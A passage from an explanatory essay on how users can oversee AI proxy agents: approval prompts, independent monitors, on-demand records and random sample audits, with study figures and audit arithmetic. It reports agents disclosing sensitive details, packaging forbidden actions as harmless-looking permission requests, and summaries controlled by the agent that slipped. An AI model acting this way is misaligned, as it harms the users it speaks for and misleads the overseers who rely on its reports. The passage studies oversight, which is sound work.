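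In the study, people who were asked only about risky messages were less worried about privacy, trusted the agent more and felt more in control than people who approved everything. Privacy concerns and trust did not differ significantly between people who could only watch and those who approved everything.

Participants in the third group also seemed better at recognizing that their agent had revealed something sensitive (68% did, compared with 62% of people who approved every message and 58% of people who could only watch). But these percentages appear to come from the 50 people in each group whose agents could use all their information. If so, the difference between 68% and 62% is only three people and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people notice more when an agent asks selectively is therefore weaker than the evidence that they feel more in control.

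That feeling could be misplaced. The checker rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 61 of the messages that contained sensitive information, or about 16%. A user who believes her proxy will ask about anything sensitive may take its silence as proof that nothing sensitive was sent.

The checker also looked only for sensitive information. Ruth's story about heart surgery could have triggered it, but Joan's complaint about chasing family might not have. A provider would have to extend the checker to cover promises, threats, apologies and claims about the user's life, and each addition would interrupt users more often.

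### A summary from an independent system

A user who is asked to approve one message may also need to know what led up to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user did want to send the auditor something.

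They had 80 volunteers approve or reject requests like this. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and judged six requests that broke the user's rules and six that didn't.

| What volunteers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
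| The user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people with the full log still approved about a third of the forbidden requests. Those who saw the facts organized around their consequences (for example, that the attachment came from the full invoices) approved fewer. The adjusted difference was about 8 percentage points, but the study was too small to be sure of this improvement. The plausible range was from 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more.

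The organized display was designed to rely on a separate monitor, which tracks the agent's actions and doesn't use the agent's own account. This would help with the summaries discussed earlier, because the system that mentioned Leila's pregnancy would no longer control whether she learned it had done so. The monitor can also report missing evidence instead of treating the action as safe. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed about one in nine.

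A monitor can trace a document to certain invoices more easily than it can judge a conversation. Recognizing that Joan wouldn't want to make her nephew feel guilty requires knowing her quite well. A good independent summary would therefore quote the sentences most likely to matter and link to the rest. Joan's own proxy had done the first part by telling her what it wrote to Patrick.

### What each substitute can establish

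| Substitute | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A record available on demand | What the proxy said in any conversation the user opens | What it said in those she has no reason to open |
| Approval before high-stakes statements | That she could have stopped a particular statement | Whether she read it, and what the proxy said without asking |
| A summary by an independent system | What that system found in the record | What it missed, and whether the record was complete |
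| An outside audit of a sample | Roughly how often the service's proxies go wrong | Whether her own proxy did |

A record available on demand can be useful even if the user rarely opens it. If the seller congratulates Leila on her pregnancy, she can check the record to see how he knew. The provider also has a reason to behave better if any user might look. But this works only if the provider keeps the records, and a user like Ruth may never get a hint that she should look.

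Approval is the only one of the four that can stop a message from going out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to oversee agents while the agents work, since people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing the results and some errors can't be undone. If Joan finds a sentence she objects to in the record the next day, she can't make Patrick forget it.

The substitutes work better together. An independent system could decide which statements need approval and summarize the rest, while the record remains available in case the user has doubts. Auditors could then check how often that system was wrong.

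### What an audit of a sample can show

Suppose that 2% of a service's conversations contain words the user would disown if she read them. If auditors read n conversations chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If 2% of conversations contain a problem, auditors who read 50 chosen at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If they read 150, the chance rises to about 95% (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Auditors can therefore learn something useful about the service without reading millions of conversations.

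By the same calculation, auditors who read 150 conversations and find nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of problems is below about 2%. After 50 clean conversations, they can say only that it is below about 6%. Even at 2%, a service that handles a million conversations would produce about 20,000 that users would disown.

These figures hold only if auditors recognize every problem, which is unlikely because users object to different things. If auditors noticed only 80% of the objectionable conversations, their chance of finding at least one in 150 would fall from 95% to about 91%. They would notice more if they knew what each user had told her proxy not to say. Auditors would also read messages from recipients who may not have agreed to this, so a provider should remove names where it can.

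The sample must also be random. If the provider chose the conversations, or users volunteered the ones they liked, finding no problems in them would be very weak evidence about the rest.

A good audit result supports a claim about the service, such as "our proxies rarely say things users would disown". That can be enough for someone deciding whether to use a proxy. It doesn't support telling Ruth that her proxy said nothing she would disown, because her conversation could be one of the exceptions.

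The average may be a poor estimate of an individual user's risk. Suppose 10% of a service's conversations are about family matters, and users would disown 11% of those but only 1% of the others. The overall rate is 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2%. Someone who uses her proxy only to write to her family faces an 11% risk, more than five times the average. Auditors could discover this by sampling each kind of conversation separately.

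The risk also grows with the number of conversations. If each conversation independently has a 2% chance of going wrong, a user who has had 100 of them has about an 87% chance that at least one went wrong. A provider could honestly tell her that any particular conversation was probably fine, but that she would probably disown something said in at least one of them.

Even much better odds wouldn't justify a flat statement about one conversation. Someone with a lottery ticket has excellent reason to think it will lose, but she can't claim that it has lost until she hears the result. Similarly, a provider with a very good audit can tell Ruth that proxies like hers seldom lie, but to say that hers didn't, it needs evidence from what her proxy wrote to her landlord.
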